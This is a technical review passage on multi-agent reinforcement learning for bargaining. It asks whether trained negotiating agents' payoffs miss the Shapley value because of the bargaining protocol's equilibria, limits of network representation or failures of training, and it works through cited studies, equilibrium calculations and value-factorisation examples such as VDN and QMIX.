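The agents were given the Shapley values as information but weren't trained to match them. An agent that knows its fair share is 0.25 has no reason to stop there if it can get 0.30, or to hold out for 0.25 if refusing would leave it worse off. Giving agents the Shapley values therefore can't show whether they learned poorly or learned perfectly under a protocol that rewards a different division. In a simplified Propose-Accept game, the equilibrium that Bachrach and colleagues calculate correlates with the Shapley value but doesn't match it.

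Bachrach and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the layer sizes, the length of training and λ by 25 per cent in either direction. They report that the agents still beat the bots, but not whether the agents' distance from the Shapley value changed, which might have helped to locate the cause.

### Later agents with memory and messages

Chen, Yang and Su (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning with emergent communication for coalitional negotiation games*, also used weighted voting and a protocol of proposals and replies. Their agents learn with SARSA(λ) too, but the network has a memory for earlier rounds and an attention mechanism that lets it weight some inputs more than others. A proposer can also send a message of three symbols from an alphabet of five. These messages are not binding and may be lies.

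Chen and colleagues report that their agents divide the gains fairly and win more than hand-written bots and other learning agents, by a larger margin when they can send messages. Winning more does not show that the agents match the Shapley value, since an agent that exploits weaker negotiators could move further from it. The new network also changes both capacity and learning, so even if these agents came closer to the Shapley value than those of Bachrach and colleagues, the comparison would not show which change was responsible.

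### Delivery companies that share their routes

A different bargaining problem shows more clearly how agents can track the Shapley value without aiming at it. In *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) study delivery companies that save money by serving each other's customers. Three companies each have one depot and three customers. Calculating Shapley values requires knowing how much every possible team would save, which means finding the shortest routes for each team. The agents bargain without these figures and must judge which partners are worth having from only the locations of the depots and customers.

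The protocol resembles Propose-Accept. A randomly chosen company proposes a team and each member's percentage of the savings, and the others accept or refuse. The negotiation lasts at most ten rounds, and each round of delay reduces the reward by 5 per cent.

In one example, companies 1 and 2 would save 0.76 together, 1 and 3 would save 0.24, and 2 and 3 only 0.01. All three would save 0.88. An equal split among three gives each company 0.29, whereas companies 1 and 2 get 0.38 each if they leave out company 3. Mak and colleagues regard the team of companies 1 and 2 as the rational choice. They cite a 1996 theorem by Okada that the members of a team in this setting share equally. The table compares that outcome with the Shapley values, calculated from the same savings.

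| Company | Shapley value | Equal split between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.342 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0 |

None of the three companies gets its Shapley value. Yet the squared correlation between the two columns is 0.91, mainly because the company left out also contributes the least. We should therefore expect a strong correlation with the Shapley value from agents that follow the theorem and divide the savings equally.

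The agents learned to do roughly that. For about the first 300 rounds of training, proposers claimed up to 90 per cent of the savings, and responders sometimes accepted. The responders then learned to refuse, which pushed the proposers towards more equal offers. By the end of training, the agents split the savings almost equally and needed 1.03 rounds of bargaining on average. Because they moved from very unequal offers to nearly equal ones, the equality can't be left over from the start of training, as it could be in the weighted voting games.

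Mak and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.76 between the agents' payoffs and the Shapley values in 2,048 new cases, meaning that the fit accounts for 76 per cent of the variation, and conclude that the outcomes are fair. This is weak support for the conclusion, because equal sharing has an even higher $R^2$ in the example without giving anyone their Shapley value. The agents did choose partners sensibly, proposing the most profitable team for themselves 77 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a bot that always proposes an equal split among all three.

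### Errors that don't add up

The errors printed beside the $R^2$ are a mean squared error of 0.08 and a mean absolute error of 0.01. Both can't be right. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so if every error is below 1, the mean squared error can't exceed the mean absolute error. More generally,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i |e_i| \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i|$$

where $e_i$ is the error in case $i$. With the printed values, at least one payoff would have to be wrong by 8 or more, or by 5 after allowing for rounding. In the example, all three companies together save only 0.88.

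Mak and colleagues may have swapped the mean absolute error and the mean squared error. In the example, equal sharing between companies 1 and 2 gives a mean absolute error of 0.066 and a mean squared error of 0.005, which is much closer to the reported figures if they are reversed. But the paper prints them in the same order twice, so this remains a guess. The order matters because a typical error of 0.08 would be as large as company 3's whole Shapley value, while 0.01 would be minor.

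### What the routing experiments add about learning

Mak and colleagues used supervised training to prepare the agents rather than to test them. Before any bargaining, they trained a network on a million examples to predict how much a given team would save. The negotiating agents started with that network's learned layers, so they did not have to learn from their winnings alone which features of a map matter. Each run then included about 20 million games, 40 times as many as in the weighted voting experiments.

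An earlier design by the same group, described in *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023), fixed the division at an equal split, so the agents learned only which team to propose and what to accept. They found the best team 79 per cent of the time. Having to learn the division as well therefore seems to have hurt the later agents' performance only a little, although the networks and training methods also differed. The earlier agents tended to settle on proposing all three companies and accepting everything before they had learned to read the map, so Mak and colleagues had to reward them for varying their choices. The network could represent better policies, but training did not reach them without this reward.

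The later study includes two ablations, each changing one setting. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds had almost no effect, with the agents finding the best team 76 per cent of the time instead of 77. Removing the penalty for delay reduced this to 68 per cent, although the agents still shared almost equally. Mak and colleagues suspect that rewards became more variable and so harder to learn from. But the change in incentives could also have contributed to the fall, because a company that refuses an offer no longer loses anything by waiting. Limited network capacity is a less likely explanation, since the same kind of network had already reached 77 per cent.

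## Could the bargaining rules themselves produce the gap?

Shapley values depend only on what each team can earn. A rational player also considers who may propose, how many rounds remain and what it would lose by refusing an offer, so perfect play under a particular protocol can lead to a division that differs from the Shapley values.

In the original European Community's Council of Ministers, for example, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Since every other country had an even number of votes, Luxembourg's vote could never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and its Shapley value was 0. In *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*, Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) model the countries dividing a sum of money, with each equally likely to make the proposal. Luxembourg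 can buy the votes it needs when it proposes and keep the rest, so its expected share is 1/21, or about 0.048. Better training would not bring that share down to zero. Propose-Accept also gives each player an equal chance of being the proposer.

### Working back from the last round

Bachrach and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for a simplified Propose-Accept game with a fixed number of rounds that all the players know. Their method, backward induction, solves the last round first and uses the result to solve the round before it. Each round takes three steps:

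1. Find each player's acceptance threshold, the smallest offer it would accept. Refusing earns a player whatever it can expect from the remaining rounds, so an offer has to be worth more than that.
2. For each possible proposer, add up the partners' thresholds in every winning team and find the cheapest team. If several are equally cheap, the proposer picks one at random.
3. Pay the partners exactly their thresholds and leave the remainder to the proposer.

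Let $V_i$ be the number of coins that player $i$ expects from the remaining rounds. The paper sets the threshold at $a_i = V_i + 1$. With $n$ players and $r$ coins, the player's expected payoff at the start of the current round is then

$$V_i' = \frac{1}{n}\Big(r - \min_{C \ni i}\sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} a_j\Big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} q_{ji}\, a_i$$

where $C$ runs over the winning teams that include $i$, and $q_{ji}$ is the probability that proposer $j$ invites player $i$.

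Suppose the reward is 20 coins in the game with two large players of weight 0.4, three small players of weight 0.2 and a quota of 1. In the last round a refusal leaves everyone with nothing, so every threshold is 1 coin. A large proposer invites the other large player and one small player, while a small proposer invites both large players. Either way the proposer keeps 18 coins. A large player gets 18 coins when it proposes and 1 coin when anyone else does, which averages (18 + 4)/5 = 4.4 coins. A small player also gets 18 coins when it proposes, but only large players invite it, and each picks just one of the three small players. Its average is 3.73 coins. With a single round, the average share of the reward is therefore 0.220 for a large player and 0.187 for a small one.

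With two rounds, these averages raise the first-round thresholds to 5.4 coins for a large player and 4.73 for a small one. A large player now requires only slightly more coins than a small one but has twice the weight, so every proposer still wants the large players. A large proposer keeps 9.87 coins and a small one 9.20. The large player's share rises to 0.315 and the small player's falls to 0.124.

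Adding a third round reverses the change. The first-round thresholds are now 7.29 coins for a large player and 3.47 for a small one, so one large player costs more than two small ones. Large proposers now invite the three small players, while small proposers invite the other two small players and only one large player. A large player's share drops to 0.205, barely more than a small player's 0.196.

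Bachrach and colleagues report only one pair of shares for this game. The shares in the table below come from working through their recursion by hand, first with their thresholds and then with thresholds in whole coins. The second version is closer to the real game, where offers must be in whole coins. A player who expects 4.4 coins from refusing would accept 5, and nobody could offer 5.4.

| Rounds | Large, paper's thresholds | Small, paper's thresholds | Large, whole coins | Small, whole coins |
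|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.124 | 0.310 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 0.131 | 0.310 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.376 | 0.083 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| 9 | 0.315 | 0.124 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.310 | 0.127 |

The Shapley values are 0.300 and 0.133 in every row. The equilibrium changes because players who expect a lot from the next round demand a larger share in this one. Proposers leave them out, which lowers their expected payoff, so one round earlier they accept a smaller share. The equilibrium would still change if the players could divide the reward as finely as they liked instead of in coins. A large player would then get 0.200, 0.280, 0.339 and 0.237 in games of one to four rounds.

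The paper gives 0.315 and 0.124 as the shares for ten rounds, but its recursion produces them for nine. The error comes from using the threshold in a round with nine more to follow, which reflects only the value of those nine rounds. Correcting a second error, in how the thresholds are rounded, brings the ten-round shares back to 0.310 and 0.127. The two errors therefore nearly cancel in this game, but there is no reason to expect that on other boards.

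Bachrach and colleagues applied the same calculation to boards drawn as in their main experiment. Since both the equilibrium shares and the agents' shares correlate strongly with the Shapley values, they concluded that the two sets of shares must correlate. That follows only if both correlations are high enough, because two quantities can each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third and none with each other. Plotting the agents' shares directly against the equilibrium shares would have been more informative, though the equilibrium would still have been for a game with a known last round, which the agents weren't playing.

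### The game without a last round

The agents played a version with no fixed last round, in which each refusal led to another round with probability $p$. Bachrach and colleagues don't report the value of $p$ they used, and they call the equilibrium of this game intractable. But on a small board it is easy to find a stationary equilibrium, in which players behave the same way in every round regardless of what happened before.

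For the same five players, let $L$ and $S$ be the shares that a large and a small player expect at the start of a round, and suppose for now that the reward is perfectly divisible. A player who refuses gets another round with probability $p$, so the thresholds are $pL$ and $pS$.

1. Try $L = 2S$, so that a large player costs exactly as much as two small ones. Because the five shares add up to 1, $L$ is 2/7 and $S$ is 1/7.
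2. The cheapest winning teams all have a total weight of 1, and each 0.2 of weight costs $p/7$. A large proposer therefore pays $3p/7$ and a small one pays $4p/7$, whichever of these teams they choose.
3. Since the teams cost the same, proposers can mix between them. Let $x$ be the probability that a proposer picks a team with both large players. A large player then receives an offer from someone else with probability $3/10 + x/2$.
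4. The large player's expected share has to equal the 2/7 assumed at the start:

$$\frac{1}{5}\Big(1 - \frac{3p}{7}\Big) + \Big(\frac{3}{10} + \frac{x}{2}\Big)\frac{2p}{7} = \frac{2}{7}$$

This gives $x = 3/(5p)$, which is a valid probability if $p$ is at least 3/5. With $p = 0.9$, for example, proposers pick a team with both large players two times in three. No proposer can keep more by choosing another team, and no responder can gain by refusing an offer at its threshold, so this is an equilibrium. If $p$ is below 3/5, everyone invites the large players whenever possible and each gets $(3-p)/(15-11p)$, which is still less than 2/7.

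In this equilibrium, a large player gets at most 0.286, below its Shapley value of 0.300. A plot of the equilibrium shares against the Shapley values would have a slope of 6/7 when $p$ is high and a lower slope otherwise. Perfectly rational agents would therefore miss the Shapley value in the same direction as the trained ones.

This is weak evidence on its own, because requiring offers in whole coins can change the result. With 20 coins and $p = 0.9$, the thresholds are 6 coins for a large player and 3 for a small one. Several values of $x$ are consistent with equilibrium, and the large player's share can be from about 0.28 to 0.33. The rules could therefore make the outcome either more or less equal than the Shapley value.

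The board with weights of 8, 7, 5, 5 and 5 is a stronger example. The two large players can win together, as can any three players, and each large player's Shapley value is 0.25. Suppose a large player asked for more than a small one. Small proposers would then invite only each other, and a large player would get offers only from the other large player. Its share would be $(1-pL)/5 + pL/5 = 1/5$, so it could not be getting more than the small players. If large players asked for less, everyone would invite them and their share would rise above 1/5. The only stationary equilibrium that treats similar players alike gives all five players 0.2, whatever the value of $p$.

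Requiring the reward to be split in whole coins makes little difference here. With 20 coins and $p = 0.9$, a large player can get between 0.200 and 0.222, well short of 0.25. An equal split is also a stationary equilibrium on boards where any three players except the weakest three can win and no two can. These two kinds of board are the simplest unequal ones, and on both, rational play would remove all the strong players' predicted advantage if the reward were divisible.

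Bachrach and colleagues report that strong players got more than weak ones. If that was also true on these two kinds of board, the agents' shares were closer to the Shapley value than those in a stationary equilibrium would be. The rules alone would then produce a larger gap than the one observed, and some effect of learning or of the network would have reduced it. Shares for each board would settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

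### What the theory of legislatures adds

Propose-Accept closely resembles David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of legislatures. A randomly chosen legislator proposes how to divide a fixed sum, the others vote, and if the proposal fails, a new proposer is chosen at random. *Models of Elections*, a set of lecture notes by Squintani, gives the main results as immediate agreement and an advantage for the proposer, who gets the largest share. If five equal players need a majority and a refusal reduces the payoffs very little, the proposer keeps 0.6 of the sum, two partners get 0.2 each and the other two get nothing. Each player's expected share is 0.2 before the proposer is chosen, but no single negotiation ends in an equal split.

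Snyder and colleagues extended this model to players with different weights. To avoid problems with indivisible votes, they replaced each player with a continuous bloc of voters. They proved that when the quota is high enough relative to the total weight, each bloc's expected payoff is exactly proportional to its weight, even though all blocs are equally likely to propose. The game with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 meets this condition, and their formula gives the same 2/7 and 1/7.

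The reason is competition between substitutes. Two players with one vote each can replace a player with two votes, so the larger player can't demand more than the two smaller ones together. The Shapley value doesn't depend on these demands. It gives equal weight to every order in which a team could assemble, including those that lead to teams whose members demand more than any proposer would give.

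A small legislature may not contain enough substitutes for this argument to work. Montero's *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* gives an exact condition for games in which players propose with probabilities proportional to their weights. Payoffs can be proportional to weight only if the winning teams with the lowest total weight could form with probabilities that give every player the same chance of being included. Montero checked 378 coalition governments in 14 countries and found that the condition held for 69 per cent of them, but for only 28 per cent of those in Italy.

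One of Montero's examples also shows that bargaining doesn't always favour the weakest player. The weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the quota is 5. To form a minimal winning team, the strongest player needs just one of the middle players but the weakest needs both, so everyone competes for the middle players.

| Weight | Proportional to weight | Shapley value | Stationary equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
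| 3 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.357 |
| 2 (each of two) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.071 |

The Shapley values in the table were calculated by hand, and the equilibrium is Montero's. Both the weakest and the strongest players get less than their Shapley values, so even the direction of the rules' effect depends on the board.

All these results rely on stationarity. Montero notes that Baron and Ferejohn found a great many equilibria without it, because players could reward or punish each other for earlier offers. If refusals cause any loss, though, all stationary equilibria of the legislative model give the same expected payoffs. Stationary play is a reasonable benchmark for the Propose-Accept agents because their network has no memory, so they could not respond to past offers unless the input included them.

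Small changes to the rules can also matter. Under an open rule, other legislators can amend a proposal before the vote. According to Squintani's summary of Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model, this reduces the proposer's advantage. But when Britz and Gersbach re-examined the open-rule game in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (2026), they found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted. Experimenters who use a published equilibrium as a benchmark should check that it holds for their exact rules.

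### Rules that lead to a fair solution

Some protocols lead selfish, rational players to a fair solution. For two players, the standard example is Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game of 1982, in which the players take turns to propose. In one version, each refusal ends the negotiation with probability $1-p$, leaving both with nothing. The first player claims a share $x$ when proposing, and the second player offers the first player a share $y$ when proposing. Each offer should leave the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing. If both value money in proportion to its amount, this means $1-x = p(1-y)$ and $y = px$, so $x = 1/(1+p)$. As $p$ approaches 1, the division approaches an equal split, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

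The same protocol also reproduces the Nash solution when the players differ in their attitude to risk. If the second player values a share at its square root, the first condition becomes $\sqrt{1-x} = p\sqrt{1-y}$, and

$$x = \frac{1-p^2}{1-p^3}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the first player gets 0.701 when proposing and 0.631 when responding. With $p = 0.99$, the shares are 0.670 and 0.663, both closer to the Nash solution of two thirds.

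Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a suitable protocol for the Shapley value in 1996. A randomly chosen player proposes a division to everyone still in the game, and it takes effect only if all of them accept. If anyone refuses, the same players usually try again, but with a small probability the proposer has to leave with only what it could earn alone, which is nothing in these voting games. The others then continue without the proposer.

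Let $x_j(T)$ be what player $j$ expects when the players in $T$ remain. A proposer has to offer each of the others what that player could expect after a refusal. Averaging over the possible proposers and simplifying, the probability of having to leave cancels out:

$$x_j(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\Big(v(T) - v(T \setminus \{j\}) + \sum_{i \in T,\, i \neq j} x_j(T \setminus \{i\})\Big)$$

This is the Shapley value, calculated by considering which player joins last when the players in $T$ join in a random order. With probability $1/|T|$, that player is $j$, who adds $v(T) - v(T \setminus \{j\})$. Otherwise another player joins last, and $j$ gets its Shapley value in the game without that player.

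In the game with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, any four players can win without the fifth, so the first difference is zero. If one large player leaves, the remaining four all need each other and get 1/4 each. If a small player leaves, a large player can expect 5/12. A large player's share in the full game is therefore (1/4 + 3 × 5/12)/5 = 0.300, which is exactly its Shapley value.

In 1989, Faruk Gul proposed a different model, in which players meet in random pairs and one can buy out the other's resources. As the time between meetings shrinks, payoffs approach the Shapley value in stationary equilibria where every meeting ends in a sale. Bachrach and colleagues cite Gul's paper but point out that such results come from particular markets and don't cover negotiation in general.

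One could also keep Propose-Accept and change only each player's chance of proposing. Making that chance equal to the player's Shapley value still leads to 2/7 and 1/7 in the game above when $p$ is 0.9. For the stationary equilibrium to match the Shapley value with a divisible reward, each large player would have to propose with probability 0.446 and each small one with probability 0.036. The experimenter would have to recalculate these probabilities for every board, which builds the desired answer into the rules.

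### What to calculate before training

The simplest improvement to the experiment would be to calculate the protocol equilibrium for each board before training any agents, using the same $p$ and coins, and then plot the agents' shares against both the equilibrium and the Shapley values. If the shares follow the equilibrium, little of the gap can be due to learning or the network. Dividing the reward more finely would also help, because with 20 coins the equilibrium may be a range rather than a single prediction.

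A bound may still be useful when an exact solution can't be found. In any stationary equilibrium of Propose-Accept with a divisible reward, the players' thresholds add up to at most $p$. A proposer can therefore give every other player their threshold and keep at least $1-p$, which guarantees each of five players an expected share of at least $(1-p)/5$. With $p = 0.5$ this minimum is 0.1, so a player whose Shapley value is below 0.1 must get more than that value on average. The bound doesn't apply to Team Patches, where solving a smaller grid with fewer players might be the only practical way to find an equilibrium.

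A more decisive experiment would train the same agents on the same boards under both Propose-Accept and the Hart–Mas-Colell protocol. If the rules cause the gap, it should largely disappear under the second protocol. If a large player with a Shapley value of 0.300 still gets 0.27, the rules no longer explain the shortfall, unless the agents are playing a non-stationary equilibrium. The second protocol might also be harder to learn, because every remaining player has to accept, and because proposers rarely leave, so the agents get little experience of the smaller games that determine their shares.

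## How can a limit of representation be shown or ruled out?

Finding weights that compute a policy proves that the network can represent it, and supervised training is a convenient way to search for them. Proving that no such weights exist is much harder, because it requires ruling out every possible setting of the weights. A training run tries only a few of these settings, so a poor fit may only mean that training failed.

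A network can fit badly because it was trained on too few examples, as a study from outside bargaining shows. Cornelisse and colleagues trained networks to predict Shapley values that measure how much each feature of a house contributes to another model's estimate of its price. The root-mean-square error was 19.72 when they used 1 per cent of the data for training and below 0.07 when they used 3 per cent. The first result alone could easily be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

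### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem seems to rule out a limit of representation. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance greater than zero, some network with a single hidden layer of the usual kinds of units stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the set.

The theorem allows the network to be as large as the tolerance requires. In an experiment, the size is fixed and we want to find out how accurate a network of that size can be. A network with 20 hidden units might be accurate to 0.001 or only to 0.1, and the theorem is consistent with both. It also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

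The Shapley value of a weighted voting game is also not a continuous function of the weights and the quota. In the five-player game with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a quota of 1 gives each large player a value of 0.300 and each small player 0.133. If the quota rises even slightly above 1, a winning team needs both large players and at least two small ones, and the values change to 0.350 and 0.100.

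Ordinary networks compute continuous functions, so around this quota their estimates have to pass through the values in between. Near the jump, some estimates for a large player will be off by about 0.025 or more, however big the network is. A bigger network can make this transition over a narrower range of quotas, which brings the average error close to zero. Whether a network can represent the Shapley value therefore depends on whether the error must be small in every game or only on average.

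### How closely networks fit the Shapley value

Cornelisse and colleagues measured the average error on a much larger scale than the supervised test in the negotiation experiment. For each number of players from 4 to 20, they generated 5,000 weighted voting games and trained a separate network on them. The weights were spread evenly from 1 to twice the number of players, and the quota averaged half the total weight. They also trained a single network on 17,500 games with 4 to 10 players, filling the places of missing players with zeros.

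The table shows the mean absolute error in a player's share, except in the last row. Each range covers five test sets, from games like those in training to games with very different weights.

| Predicted quantity | Separate network for each size | One network for all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.018–0.019 | 0.019–0.036 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.017–0.018 | 0.018–0.056 |
| Least-core shares | 0.029–0.031 | 0.028–0.045 |
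| Largest incentive to leave, in the least core | 0.014–0.015 | 0.027–0.050 |

If Shapley values were proportional to weight, always predicting an equal split would give an average error of about 0.045 over these sizes. The trained networks have much smaller errors. A stricter baseline would predict each player's share of the total weight without using the quota, but the error table doesn't include it.

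The error also varies widely with the size of the game. For the Shapley value, it ranges from 0.004 to 0.069 and rises roughly with the average share, which is larger when there are fewer players, so it is probably well above 0.019 for five players. An error that large matters on boards such as the one with weights of 8, 7, 5, 5 and 5, where even an equal split is off by only 0.05 for a large player. Part of the error may also come from the reference answers, since Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the Shapley values for nine or more players by sampling random orders.

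Cornelisse and colleagues trained the single network on games with no more than 10 players and found no significant loss of accuracy in games with up to 20. But the average share falls to 0.05 with 20 players, so an error of 0.03 that would be tolerable in a small game is more than half the average share.

### Why the least core is harder to fit

The least core minimises the largest incentive any team has to leave. A team $C$'s incentive to leave under a division $p$ is its excess, $v(C) - \sum_{i \in C} p_i$, where the sum is the total the team receives. In the five-player game with a quota of 1, the weakest winning teams receive 5/7 in the least core, so their excess is 2/7.

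Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the least core is harder to learn because a small change in the weights or the quota can change it greatly. In the five-player game, for example, raising the quota slightly above 1 makes any single small player dispensable, and every division that gives the small players nothing is then in the least core. If the large players share equally, each one's share rises from 0.286 to 0.500, while its Shapley value rises by only 0.05.

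Any split between the large players is in the least core, though, even one that gives everything to one of them. The network therefore has to reproduce whichever split the experimenters' algorithm happened to return. If those splits follow no pattern that the network can detect, minimising the squared error leads it to predict their average. Part of the resulting error would then arise because the problem has more than one correct answer, not because the network lacks capacity.

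The jumps cause errors in all the solutions. When Cornelisse and colleagues fixed the weights and increased the quota in steps of 0.1, their networks followed the general trend but did poorly near the jumps.

### A 40 per cent failure rate

Zizzo and Sgroi (2001), in *Bounded-Rational Behavior by Neural Networks in Normal Form Games*, trained a network to play matrix games unrelated to fair division. In each game, two players each choose one of three actions. The payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there is exactly one Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The network was trained on example games labelled with the equilibrium action, and it found the equilibrium in about 60 per cent of new games. *Strategy Learning in 3x3 Games by Neural Networks* reports the same success rate.

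The network's choices most resembled two rules of thumb. One is to pick the action with the highest total payoff, which is the best choice against someone who acts at random. The other is to assume the opponent follows the first rule and choose the best response.

Zizzo and Sgroi argue that a network could in principle solve every such game, but that backpropagation, the standard training method, doesn't find the solution. The success rate is equally compatible with a network that is too small. One can separate these explanations without any training by choosing the weights by hand. Suppose each hidden unit outputs 1 if its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise:

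1. In the first hidden layer, 18 units compare pairs of payoffs. There are three pairs for each of a player's possible opposing actions, which makes nine comparisons per player.
2. In the second hidden layer, nine units stand for the nine possible outcomes. A unit switches on if four of the comparisons show that neither player would gain by changing action.
3. For each of the network's own actions, an output adds up the three units for the outcomes that include it.

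This network solves every game with a single such equilibrium. Smooth units with large weights can closely approximate the thresholds, except where two payoffs are nearly equal. Zizzo and Sgroi's network also had two hidden layers. If these had at least 18 and 9 units, a lack of capacity can't account for a 40 per cent failure rate, and their explanation is right.

### Proving a limit

Proving that a limit of representation exists requires a property that every setting of the weights shares. The best examples come from games in which all agents receive the same reward. Since there is nothing to divide, these games test efficiency (whether the agents find the most rewarding combination of actions) rather than fairness, but the same method of proof applies to fairness.

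*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-step game for two agents. First, one agent chooses between a safe game and a risky one. Then both agents choose action A or B. The safe game always gives a reward of 7, while the risky one gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The best plan is to enter the risky game and have both agents choose B.

Rashid and colleagues tested a value decomposition network (VDN), among other methods. VDN estimates the value of a pair of actions by adding one number from each agent, so its estimates for (A, A) and (B, B) always add up to the same total as its estimates for (A, B) and (B, A). In the risky game, the correct totals are 8 and 2. Because they differ by 6, any additive estimate must be wrong by at least 1.5 for at least one pair.

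During training, the agents chose all their actions at random, which ensured that they saw every outcome. If the four pairs are equally common, the additive function with the smallest squared error is

$$\hat{Q}(a_1, a_2) = \bar{r}_1(a_1) + \bar{r}_2(a_2) - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}_i(a_i)$ is the average payoff when agent $i$ chooses $a_i$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average of all four payoffs. Choosing A pays 0.5 on average, choosing B pays 4.5, and the overall average is 2.5. The estimate for (B, B) is therefore 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5.

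| Actions in the risky game | Payoff | Best additive fit | Trained VDN | Trained QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

Because 6.5 is less than 7, VDN chose the safe game. QMIX replaces the sum with a small network that combines the agents' numbers nonlinearly. The only restriction is that raising one agent's number can never lower the total. QMIX fitted the payoffs almost exactly and earned 8.

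QMIX also combines the numbers differently depending on the state of the game, which could have explained its success, so Rashid and colleagues tested variants. Two additive methods with this information still earned 7, while a nonlinear one without it earned 8. Together with the close match between the calculated and trained values, these results make a convincing case that the additive form caused the error.

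### Wrong values and wrong choices

Rashid and colleagues conclude that representational capacity is the only limitation left under full exploration. This holds for representing all the values correctly, but an additive function can still represent the right choice. For example, it could assign 8 to (B, B), 1 to each mixed pair and −6 to (A, A). Only the value for (A, A) is wrong, and the agents would enter the risky game.

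VDN didn't learn this function because (A, A) was as common in training as (B, B), so the error of −6 would have cost too much. Suppose instead that each agent chooses B in the risky game with probability $q$. The best additive fit then values (B, B) at

$$8 - 6(1-q)^2$$

This is 6.5 when $q$ is one half, and it exceeds 7 when $q$ is above about 0.59. The same network should therefore make the right choice with less random exploration. In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that additive learning has at least one stable solution that leads to the best policy if the agents mostly follow their current policy and explore only a little.

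A bargaining agent that ranks offers by their estimated value could have the same problem. Its network might be able to rank the best offer first, but only with large errors in its estimates for other offers. Whether training produces that ranking depends on how often those other offers come up.

### Larger networks with the same structure

Another way to test for a structural limit is to enlarge the network without changing its structure. Wang and colleagues did this in a shared-reward game like Garrido-Merchán's, with the same payoffs of 8, −12 and 0 but three actions per agent. They enlarged VDN and QMIX to about as many parameters as QPLEX, a method whose structure can represent these payoffs.

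| | Both choose the first action | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 |
| VDN | −6.23 | −4.90 | −3.57 |
| Enlarged VDN | −6.24 | −4.90 | −3.57 |
| QMIX | −7.98 | −7.98 | 0.00 |
| Enlarged QMIX | −8.03 | −8.03 | −0.01 |
| QPLEX | 7.98 | about −12.1 | about 0 |

The extra parameters made almost no difference. For VDN, the formula for the best additive fit gives −6.22, −4.89 and −3.56, so the original network had already done about as well as any additive network could.

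Wang and colleagues explain QMIX's failure in the same way, but here the explanation is incomplete. QMIX can't fit the payoffs exactly, because the first action is an agent's best choice if its partner also chooses it and its worst choice otherwise. But it could represent a function that assigns 8 to the outcome in which both agents choose the first action and −6 to the other eight outcomes. The squared errors of this function add up to 288, compared with about 320 for the function QMIX learned.

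QMIX could therefore have fitted the payoffs better and also made the right choice. Its structure rules out a perfect fit, but the wrong choice is at least partly a failure of training. Testing a larger network doesn't show this, since a training problem may persist even with more parameters.

### Games with six agents

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues tested many more structures in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In their games, six agents each move once and share a reward, so these too are tests of efficiency. Some structures add up one number per agent, while others add up numbers for pairs or groups of three. A joint network has a separate output for every combination of actions. All the networks trained on 100,000 randomly chosen combinations.

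The networks always received the same input, so each one only had to store one number per output, which even a very small network can do. Any limit of representation must therefore come from adding up the numbers, and the joint network had no such limit.

In the Climb game, each agent has three actions. The team gets 6 if everyone chooses the first action, 3 if nobody does, and 0 otherwise. The joint network could represent these payoffs exactly but had been trained on each of the 729 combinations only about 137 times. Its average loss of 2.7 implies that it missed the best combination in nine of ten runs. Castellini and colleagues attribute this to too little training, and the experiment's design supports that explanation.

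Adding up numbers for all pairs of agents led to the best combination, but adding them up for all groups of three did not, even though the average error was lower for groups of three (0.17 against 0.25). Sums over groups of three can represent everything that sums over pairs can, so this failure can't come from an inability to represent the right choice.

The success of the pairs was largely luck. Their best possible fit ranks the winning combination first, although it values it at 3.2 instead of 6. If that combination paid nothing, the best fit would still rank it first, with a value of 2.6. The fit curves upwards whatever the winning combination pays, because the team gets 3 when nobody chooses the first action. So a correct choice doesn't prove that a network represents the payoffs.

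In another game, the Platonia dilemma, the team gets 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and nothing otherwise. All the additive methods gave the highest value to nobody sending one. When the others act at random, an agent gets a higher average reward by staying idle. The joint network solved the game.

### Networks that treat players alike

Sometimes the limit comes from symmetry. A network is equivariant if reordering the players in its input reorders its outputs in the same way. Such a network gives identical outputs to two players with identical inputs.

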